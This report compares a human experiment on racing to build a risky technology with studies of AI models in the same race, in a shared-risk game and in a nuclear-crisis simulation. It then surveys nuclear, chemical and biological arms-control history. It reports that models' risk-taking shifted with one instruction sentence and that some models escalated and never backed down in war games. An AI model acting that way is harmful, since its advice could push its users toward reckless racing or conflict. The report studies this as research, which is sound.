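| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form an assurance game, because each player does better by matching the other, whether the other chooses Safe or Unsafe.

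But participants could change their minds between rounds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe choice is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who makes that one choice takes on a 10% risk and earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

### What people did

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

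Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. To measure attitudes to risk, they asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

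The 10% group was added later. Its participants chose Unsafe significantly more often than those in the other two groups in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups were also made up quite differently. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, against 23% of the 60% group. Some of the eight-point gap may therefore be due to differences between the participants rather than risk.

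Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. The odds of an Unsafe choice more than doubled if the rival had just made one. For example, someone who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe choice would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. Participants who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it again later, but this pattern was weaker.

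The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a participant trailed raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out participants' first choices. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Falling behind could still have a real effect that these data mask, because Unsafe choices move players into the lead, so the leaders will include many people who prefer Unsafe whatever their position.

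These patterns came from a search after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment. That experiment should also include people who develop the technology without a rival. Everyone in the original experiment had a rival, so its results can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

### From a £2 prize to a shared disaster

Experiments with small stakes are good enough for testing whether people react to one another, but much less useful for predicting how an executive would weigh billions of dollars against a small chance of human extinction. Fear might make the executive more careful than someone playing for £2, or the larger prize might make the executive less careful.

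Anonymity probably made cooperation harder. Participants could not talk, make promises or earn a reputation that would follow them into another race. But they saw their rival's choice, earnings and accumulated risk after every round, which is far more than AI companies know about one another. Even with this unusually good verification, more than half of their choices were Unsafe.

Each player's risk was private, which is the biggest difference from a shared disaster. A setback did not harm the rival, and a player could avoid one by coming second. Neither would be true if an AI system escaped human control. This difference could bias the results in either direction. Companies might be more reckless than the participants, because a company can impose much of its risk on the public, while participants bore the full risk of their own Unsafe choices. But companies that fear a shared disaster have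 a reason to restrain one another that the participants lacked.

An older experiment, described in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, did make the risk collective. Six people received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing that money too. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

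Failure made sense when the risk of loss was 10%, since a person who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, against €20 for someone who paid a fair share. At 90%, a person who paid nothing in a failing group could expect to keep only €4. Half the groups at that risk failed, although everyone in them would have gained from splitting the cost equally.

People therefore seem to respond to the size of a shared risk, but even a very large risk does not guarantee cooperation. The contrast with the AI race is loose, because a group that was €2 short failed completely, so small changes in generosity could greatly affect success. The game also had no prize for finishing first. An experiment would have to combine such a prize with a disaster that hits everyone to represent the situation that worries AI researchers.

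Communication might improve the results. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used a similar game with groups of three, seven or eleven people and found that even minimal communication helped them. AI developers and governments can say much more to one another than these players could, but they also have more to gain by lying.

### AI models in the same race

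In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues compared the human participants with seven language models playing the two-player race. Five were small or inexpensive, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Cautious at every level of risk |
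| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Usually opened with Safe; the rival's last move best predicted its next one |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Almost always Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No clear response to risk |
| People | 56% | Varied widely |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Fell from 100% at the lowest risk to 54% at the highest |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Fell from 84% to 63% |
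| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Fell from 100% to 70% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but most of the models varied their play much less than people did. Pham and colleagues found 11 common patterns of play, which covered about 87% of the records they compared. People used all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fitted just three, and every Claude Opus 5 game fitted one of two. GPT-5.4-nano was less predictable, and about half of its games fitted none of the patterns. If several companies relied on the same model for advice, they might all be careful or all be reckless.

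Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe one time in three overall, which implies that it chose Safe at the middle level of risk as well as the highest. This policy worked well for both copies when the model played against itself. In the earnings table, two players who make the same choice do better if both choose Unsafe at 10% risk and if both choose Safe at 60% and 90%. But a different rival could have beaten Claude Opus 5 at the higher levels with one well-timed Unsafe choice.

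Instructions strongly affected the models' choices. Pham and colleagues told some models how their company's executive felt about risk, using a six-step scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the executive from most cautious to most risk-taking raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let a model make such decisions could get almost any policy it wanted by changing one sentence of the instructions. People's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference, although measuring someone's attitude is not the same as giving them a direct instruction.

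Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Adding rivals did not steadily increase risk-taking, contrary to what several formal models predict. This is weak evidence against those models, because adding players also changed the payments and lengthened the instructions. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% when leading or tied for the lead, as the "falling behind" account suggests. GPT-5.4-nano played much the same way in any position.

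A model can make a plausible move without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested for this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round had changed the race only 22% of the time. The seven newer models may well be better at this, but Pham and colleagues did not test them on it.

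### AI models facing a shared loss

Huynh and colleagues had five models play the six-player game with the common fund. At every risk above zero, four of them contributed roughly the fair share of 20 units out of 40. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and the money could not benefit anyone.

The models seem to contribute more from habit than judgement. Three of them could usually identify which choice would pay better at a given risk, but they contributed about the same amount regardless. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own cash mattered, most wasted less money at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at a 10% risk and a fair share at 90%. A model that cooperates in a test may therefore not be weighing the danger, and it could stop cooperating under different instructions.

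A group that cooperated well could fail when one member was replaced by a different model. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time by each paying exactly their share. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen3-235B tended to pay nothing in the last round. Groups of more generous models could make up the shortfall. Developers could not compensate for one another in this way if a single unsafe system could cause the disaster.

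### War games

Models that cooperate in one game can be aggressive in another. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. None ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides' threats were credible. Some of these models differed from those in the other experiments, so the contrast could come from the models as well as the setting. Either way, a government should not assume that an AI adviser that cooperates over a common fund will also favour restraint in a crisis.

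Exercises with human experts offer more realistic roles but less experimental control. RAND, an American research organisation, has run 52 exercises based on nine scenarios about AGI, according to Girven. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants played advisers to an American president and learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company believed it had already built AGI and wanted the government's support.

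Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise could not test whether China would have agreed.

The players' recommendations also depended on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected one were more willing to bypass the government's normal procedures. None could settle the question during the exercise, and they wanted the government to be able to assess it quickly in a real crisis.

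## When did the nuclear rivals cooperate?

The nuclear arms race combined a prize for getting ahead with the risk of a disaster that would have struck both sides. No experiment has yet combined these two features. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for more than forty years. They also signed several agreements to limit the race, but kept building weapons that the agreements allowed.

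### Racing a rival that was not racing

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein signed it. Fear of a German bomb later led many scientists to join the Manhattan Project, which used 0.4% of American national output in 1944. Yet Germany had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Its physicists and armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war.

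The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) argues that scientists were right to urge a bomb programme in 1942, given how little they knew. But better intelligence might have delayed nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union could not have stolen secrets from an American project that didn't exist.

The Allies kept working on the bomb even after they had good evidence, by late 1944, that Germany did not have one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left because his reason for working there no longer applied, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Secrecy had also alerted another rival, the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

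In the late 1950s many American analysts believed in a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union far ahead in intercontinental missiles and soon to have hundreds. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The American army and navy doubted the gap, but officials sidelined their objections. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate that drew on satellite photographs put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty for the United States.

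The United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 an American official announced that the Soviet Union was behind. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his lack of long-range ones. He behaved rather like the trailing state in the model by Stafford and colleagues, where a state that is behind gambles if it is hostile and still has a chance. Correcting the mistake about who was ahead removed one reason to race, but it may have helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

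Americans also made the opposite mistake of underestimating the Soviet Union, so these two cases do not show that most feared races are imaginary. One American war plan assumed that the United States would probably be the only country with atomic bombs until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs. The plan, written by a State Department committee and expert advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, called for a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The planners thought inspecting national plants would not be enough. They also wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries, so that no country would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

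*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept making bombs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

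Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

Each plan therefore required the other side to take the first serious risk. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies, and that Baruch wanted them to give up both before he decided whether to continue negotiating.

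The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further.

By then neither government was negotiating with much hope of a deal. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. OSTI's *International Control*, a Department of Energy history, stresses that the United States had sent most of its troops home and relied on the bomb to deter the large Soviet army in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe add that few American officials worried enough about an arms race, because they expected to stay ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan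 Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

### Could any version have worked?

The dispute over the veto was probably the easiest to settle. As the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out at the time, if a great power broke the agreement, the others could go to war over it regardless of the voting rules. Baruch could also have made the first step fairer by proposing that both countries open their nuclear sites at the same time.

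But inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them which Soviet plants to bomb, and some American generals favoured doing so. A country can stop handing over bombs halfway through a deal, but it cannot take back a map or weapon design that its rival has already seen. Smaller steps would have made the plan less risky but would not have solved this problem.

An agreement might have been easier to reach before anyone had a bomb, because the United States would not have had to give up weapons it already had. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr suggested to Churchill and Roosevelt that they tell Stalin about the bomb project and start negotiating. But Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, and he was as opposed to foreign inspectors then as he was two years later.

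Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have been enough. They think success would have required a much bigger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or two sides of roughly equal strength. Their evidence is weaker on the Soviet side, where historians have had fewer documents. The point about equal strength fits later events, since the superpowers did not agree to limit their missiles until the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. By then, their combined arsenals had already grown from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

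### What the superpowers agreed after Cuba

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters offering a settlement. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. The agreement was easy to keep because neither side could gain much by breaking it and neither had to give up any weapons.

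The agreements that did limit weapons all left room for competition.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Air samples, satellites and other equipment outside the rival's territory | Test underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | International inspections of civilian nuclear sites | The five recognised nuclear powers could keep and enlarge their arsenals |
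| Moscow agreements, 1972 | Missile defences and the number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Put more warheads on each missile |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factories | Keep missiles on ships and aircraft, and longer-range missiles on land |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, at 1,550 each | Satellites, exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year | Keep warheads in storage and short-range nuclear weapons |

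The test ban covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance. The negotiators had hoped to ban all tests, but an underground explosion can resemble an earthquake. The United States wanted to inspect seven suspicious sites a year, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Both countries then moved their tests underground, where they tested more weapons than they had in all the years before the treaty. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of new warheads.

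### Civilian technology in exchange for restraint

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries could have nuclear weapons within a decade. Neither superpower wanted this, so they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty while competing in almost everything else. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return they could get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

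About 40 countries have been capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shares civilian nuclear technology and inspects how countries use it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without nuclear weapons, though they accept that the protection of nuclear-armed allies also kept down the number of nuclear-armed states.

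The bargain had weaknesses. India, which never joined the treaty, set off its first nuclear explosion in 1974 with plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq joined the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. Inspectors discovered how far the programme had advanced only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

### The same bargain for AI

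Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader in AI could make a similar deal with a country that was behind. The leader would share some of its discoveries if the laggard agreed not to develop the most dangerous technology. The laggard would avoid repeating the leader's mistakes, and the leader would feel less pressure to rush.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid every year while the laggard did no research, the gap would widen until the laggard could no longer catch up. The leader could then stop paying, so a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. One large payment in advance would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. But if the leader shared knowledge, the laggard would stay close enough to rejoin the race if the sharing stopped. This threat gives the leader a reason to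 keep its promise, which eases the commitment problem that Fearon describes.

The deal depends on how far apart the two are. When early AI advances bring only small benefits, a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When those benefits are larger and being first matters a lot, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. But if the laggard is too close, it may refuse, presumably because it has a good chance of winning. Stafford and Trager find that the deal can survive imperfect monitoring by either side.

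They suggest two ways to define what the leader owes. It could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular advances on a schedule. Chinese developers are only about three months behind, so research much older than that might be worth little to them. To offer something useful, the leader would have to share its recent work, which it would least like to give away.

The nuclear precedent also has limits. The countries that gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology were mostly not the superpowers' main rivals, and the superpowers never made this bargain with each other. Stafford and Trager themselves point out that once a country can destroy its enemy, more warheads add little, whereas more capable AI may always be useful. A power station cannot be used as a bomb, but a model that the leader in AI shared with a rival for medical research might also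 help the rival build a more dangerous one.

### Limiting missiles and defences

The Moscow agreements of May 1972 restricted each side to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site. Both sides had a reason to leave their own cities undefended. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after being struck first. Each side could therefore see the other's defences as preparation for an attack, and the obvious response was to build more missiles.

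This precedent raises a problem for Drexler's plan to escape an arms race by building overwhelming defences, because the superpowers feared what would happen before defences became that strong.

The agreements also froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. Satellites like those that had disproved the missile gap could count launch silos, and each side promised not to hide its launchers or interfere with the other's satellites. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreements did not limit that number. Both arsenals kept growing, with three warheads on each American Minuteman III and up to ten on one type of Soviet missile.

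The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study issued after the agreements, suggested that the future of the world might depend on the next round of talks. Those talks produced a treaty in 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that year and the US Senate never approved the treaty. Both sides still broadly kept to its limits for several years.

The INF Treaty of 1987 went much further and abolished a whole class of missiles. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. American inspectors lived near a missile factory in Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Stalin would never have allowed such inspections. Inspection technology had improved since 1946, but the political change mattered more. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to escape the cost of the arms race and was willing to let foreigners look inside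 Soviet factories.

Even so, Gorbachev and President Reagan had failed to agree on much deeper cuts at a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, because Reagan would not accept limits on his plan for missile defences in space.

### Helping a rival keep its weapons safe

In the early 1960s, American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks called permissive action links, which stop anyone without the right code from detonating the weapons. American officials described the idea to the Soviets because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans.

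The United States did not help every country protect its nuclear weapons with locks that prevent unauthorized use. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the United States refused for fear of revealing how its own weapons worked. After 2001 it gave Pakistan fences, detectors and training to protect its nuclear weapons, but not the locks. Pakistan was also wary of accepting American devices that might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons.

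The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares cases like these in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that the complexity of the technology matters. An official can explain the basic idea of a lock in a speech, but to help a rival install an advanced one, engineers have to work together closely and may give away secrets. Such help is more likely if scientists on both sides already know and trust one another. American and Soviet scientists ran joint experiments on measuring nuclear tests in 1988, and in the 1990s they cooperated closely to protect Russian warheads and nuclear material. The Americans had much shorter and weaker ties with Chinese weapons scientists.

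RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. It recommends starting contacts between experts early, since later cooperation might depend on them. But it warns that help with safety could make Chinese AI more capable, and suggests that discussing how to manage risks and report incidents may be wiser than sharing technology.

### Did the agreements end the race?

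The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, 23 years after the test ban. They have since fallen to about 12,000, mostly after the Cold War ended, and treaties were only part of the reason. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts within days.

Until the late 1980s, the agreements limited the arms race without ending it. They mostly restricted what each side could easily observe, and the superpowers competed in whatever remained legal. The agreements may still have prevented a larger buildup, since large missile defences in the 1970s might have led each side to build even more missiles to overwhelm the other's.

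Luck also helped prevent nuclear war, so the absence of war is not good evidence that the agreements had made the race safe. At the height of the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm.

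We can learn little from survival alone, as a simple calculation shows. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons for about 42 years, from 1949 to 1991. The table gives the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout that period at three constant hazard rates.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of no nuclear war in 42 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 2% | 43% |

The rivals were only about 2.2 times as likely to survive at the lowest of these rates as at the highest. Someone who thought the two rates equally plausible in 1949 should still have given the higher one a probability of about 31% in 1991.

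### The treaties end

The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, mainly to protect itself against smaller states such as North Korea. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build such missiles without limit. In both cases, countries outside a two-party treaty made it less attractive to the United States.

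New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two countries negotiated, but President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that included China.

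Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. If there was an understanding, it did not lead to a treaty. In August, when the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the United States had declined to hold talks under current conditions.

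Bringing China into arms-control agreements is difficult because its arsenal is much smaller. In 2025 it had roughly 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, including retired ones. Equal limits would let China build up or force the other two to make enormous cuts, while unequal limits would require China to accept permanent inferiority. American and Chinese officials last held formal arms-control talks in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Non-governmental experts from the two countries still meet, most recently in July 2026 at a dialogue on nuclear security that NTI (2026), an American non-profit, helped to organise.

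Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held a formal dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no agreement to reduce weapons.

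The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes a small change in Xi's statement before the meeting, which did not repeat China's usual demand that Russia and the United States make deep cuts before China negotiates. But Trump told Fox News that same morning that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his. He said this would be hard.

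## Why was the chemical weapons ban easier to enforce than the biological one?

Governments agreed to give up all biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and all chemical weapons in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whereas the nuclear powers limited some of their weapons and kept the rest. Only the chemical ban came with inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The Soviet Union broke the biological ban on a huge scale for 17 years before a defector exposed it.

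### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up its own, proposed a treaty on biological weapons, separate from chemical ones, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union objected that this might speed up the chemical arms race, according to NTI, but it suddenly dropped its objection in March 1971. That August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of the treaty.

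Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to make or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The same bacterium can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on how much a laboratory has and why. In a legal note for the United Nations, Tuzmukhamedov contrasts the treaty with others of the same period, which relied on inspectors or satellites. A country that suspects a violation can only consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

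### The secret Soviet programme

Sometime between 1969 and 1971, while Soviet diplomats were negotiating the ban, their leaders decided to build a much larger biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision largely to two men. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing programme and wanted to save it from colleagues who thought it useless. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science had fallen far behind. Former colleagues said that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons but knew what the Communist Party would pay for. He supposedly remarked that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

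Scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme developed weapons from smallpox, plague, anthrax and the Marburg virus. The programme had five military facilities. Nearly 50 more institutes and factories worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug-making organisation called Biopreparat, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The cover was convincing because the Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements.

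At mandatory briefings, the KGB told Biopreparat's scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons. When four Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories in 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets suspected that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which was similar to what the Soviet Union itself was doing.

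It is unclear how many leaders believed this. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the American programme had ended, but may not have told the generals and politicians who relied on them. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win funding for new weapons. American disinformation may have strengthened the mistaken belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Soviet officials seem to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. Thorough inspections in both countries might have corrected an honest mistake, but they would not have removed Ovchinnikov's motive.

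In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause, but the biological weapons treaty gave them no right to visit the plant.

Defectors exposed the Soviet programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and his account led American and British leaders to confront Mikhail Gorbachev, as Wright (2001) describes in *Vladimir Pasechnik*. Another senior scientist defected in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation that year and agreed to let American and British experts visit Russian sites, but Russia never opened its military biological institutes. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has again claimed that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

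### Thirty years of talks about inspections

In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have required countries to declare important laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said the visits would not catch a determined cheat and could expose both commercial secrets and research on defence against biological attack. UnHerd (2022) attributes American resistance mainly to companies, which had disliked Russian visits to American sites in the 1990s. But the government also had secrets of its own, and that September journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, which American officials considered defensive work.

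Members started again in 2022 with a working group that can decide only by consensus. By the end of its August 2026 session, they had at least informally agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). None of this counts unless they agree on the whole document. The group's last scheduled session is from 7 to 11 December 2026. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned wording about legally binding measures.

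Even an agreement in December would not start inspections. The draft would create bodies for scientific advice and international assistance, and another working group to discuss verification. A review conference in 2027 would then consider the results.

### How the chemical ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Every member must declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Members must also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals on the treaty's three lists.

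| List | Example | Civilian use | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | A country may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Inspectors visit plants that handle more than a set amount |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Plastics | Inspectors visit a selection of the larger plants |

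These routine inspections cover only declared sites. To check for hidden ones, any member country can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected country may cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms inspectors enter, but it must then address their concerns some other way. No government demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

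Chemical companies helped design the system, and negotiators tested inspections at working plants before finishing the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Companies also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join, since the treaty restricts trade with non-members in the more dangerous chemicals.

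Eight countries declared stockpiles of chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying the largest stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished destroying its own in 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. The United States was late because destroying the weapons safely was expensive and difficult, but inspectors knew throughout how much remained.

### Syria keeps some of its weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the convention within weeks under a deal that Russia helped to arrange. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed.

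Inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration. In April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. Syrian forces also attacked towns with chlorine, which every country needs to purify drinking water.

International investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, but Russia ended their mandate in 2017 with a Security Council veto. The OPCW's members then gave its own staff the power to name those responsible. The United States bombed Syrian military sites in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 chemical weapons sites, about four times as many as Assad's government had declared.

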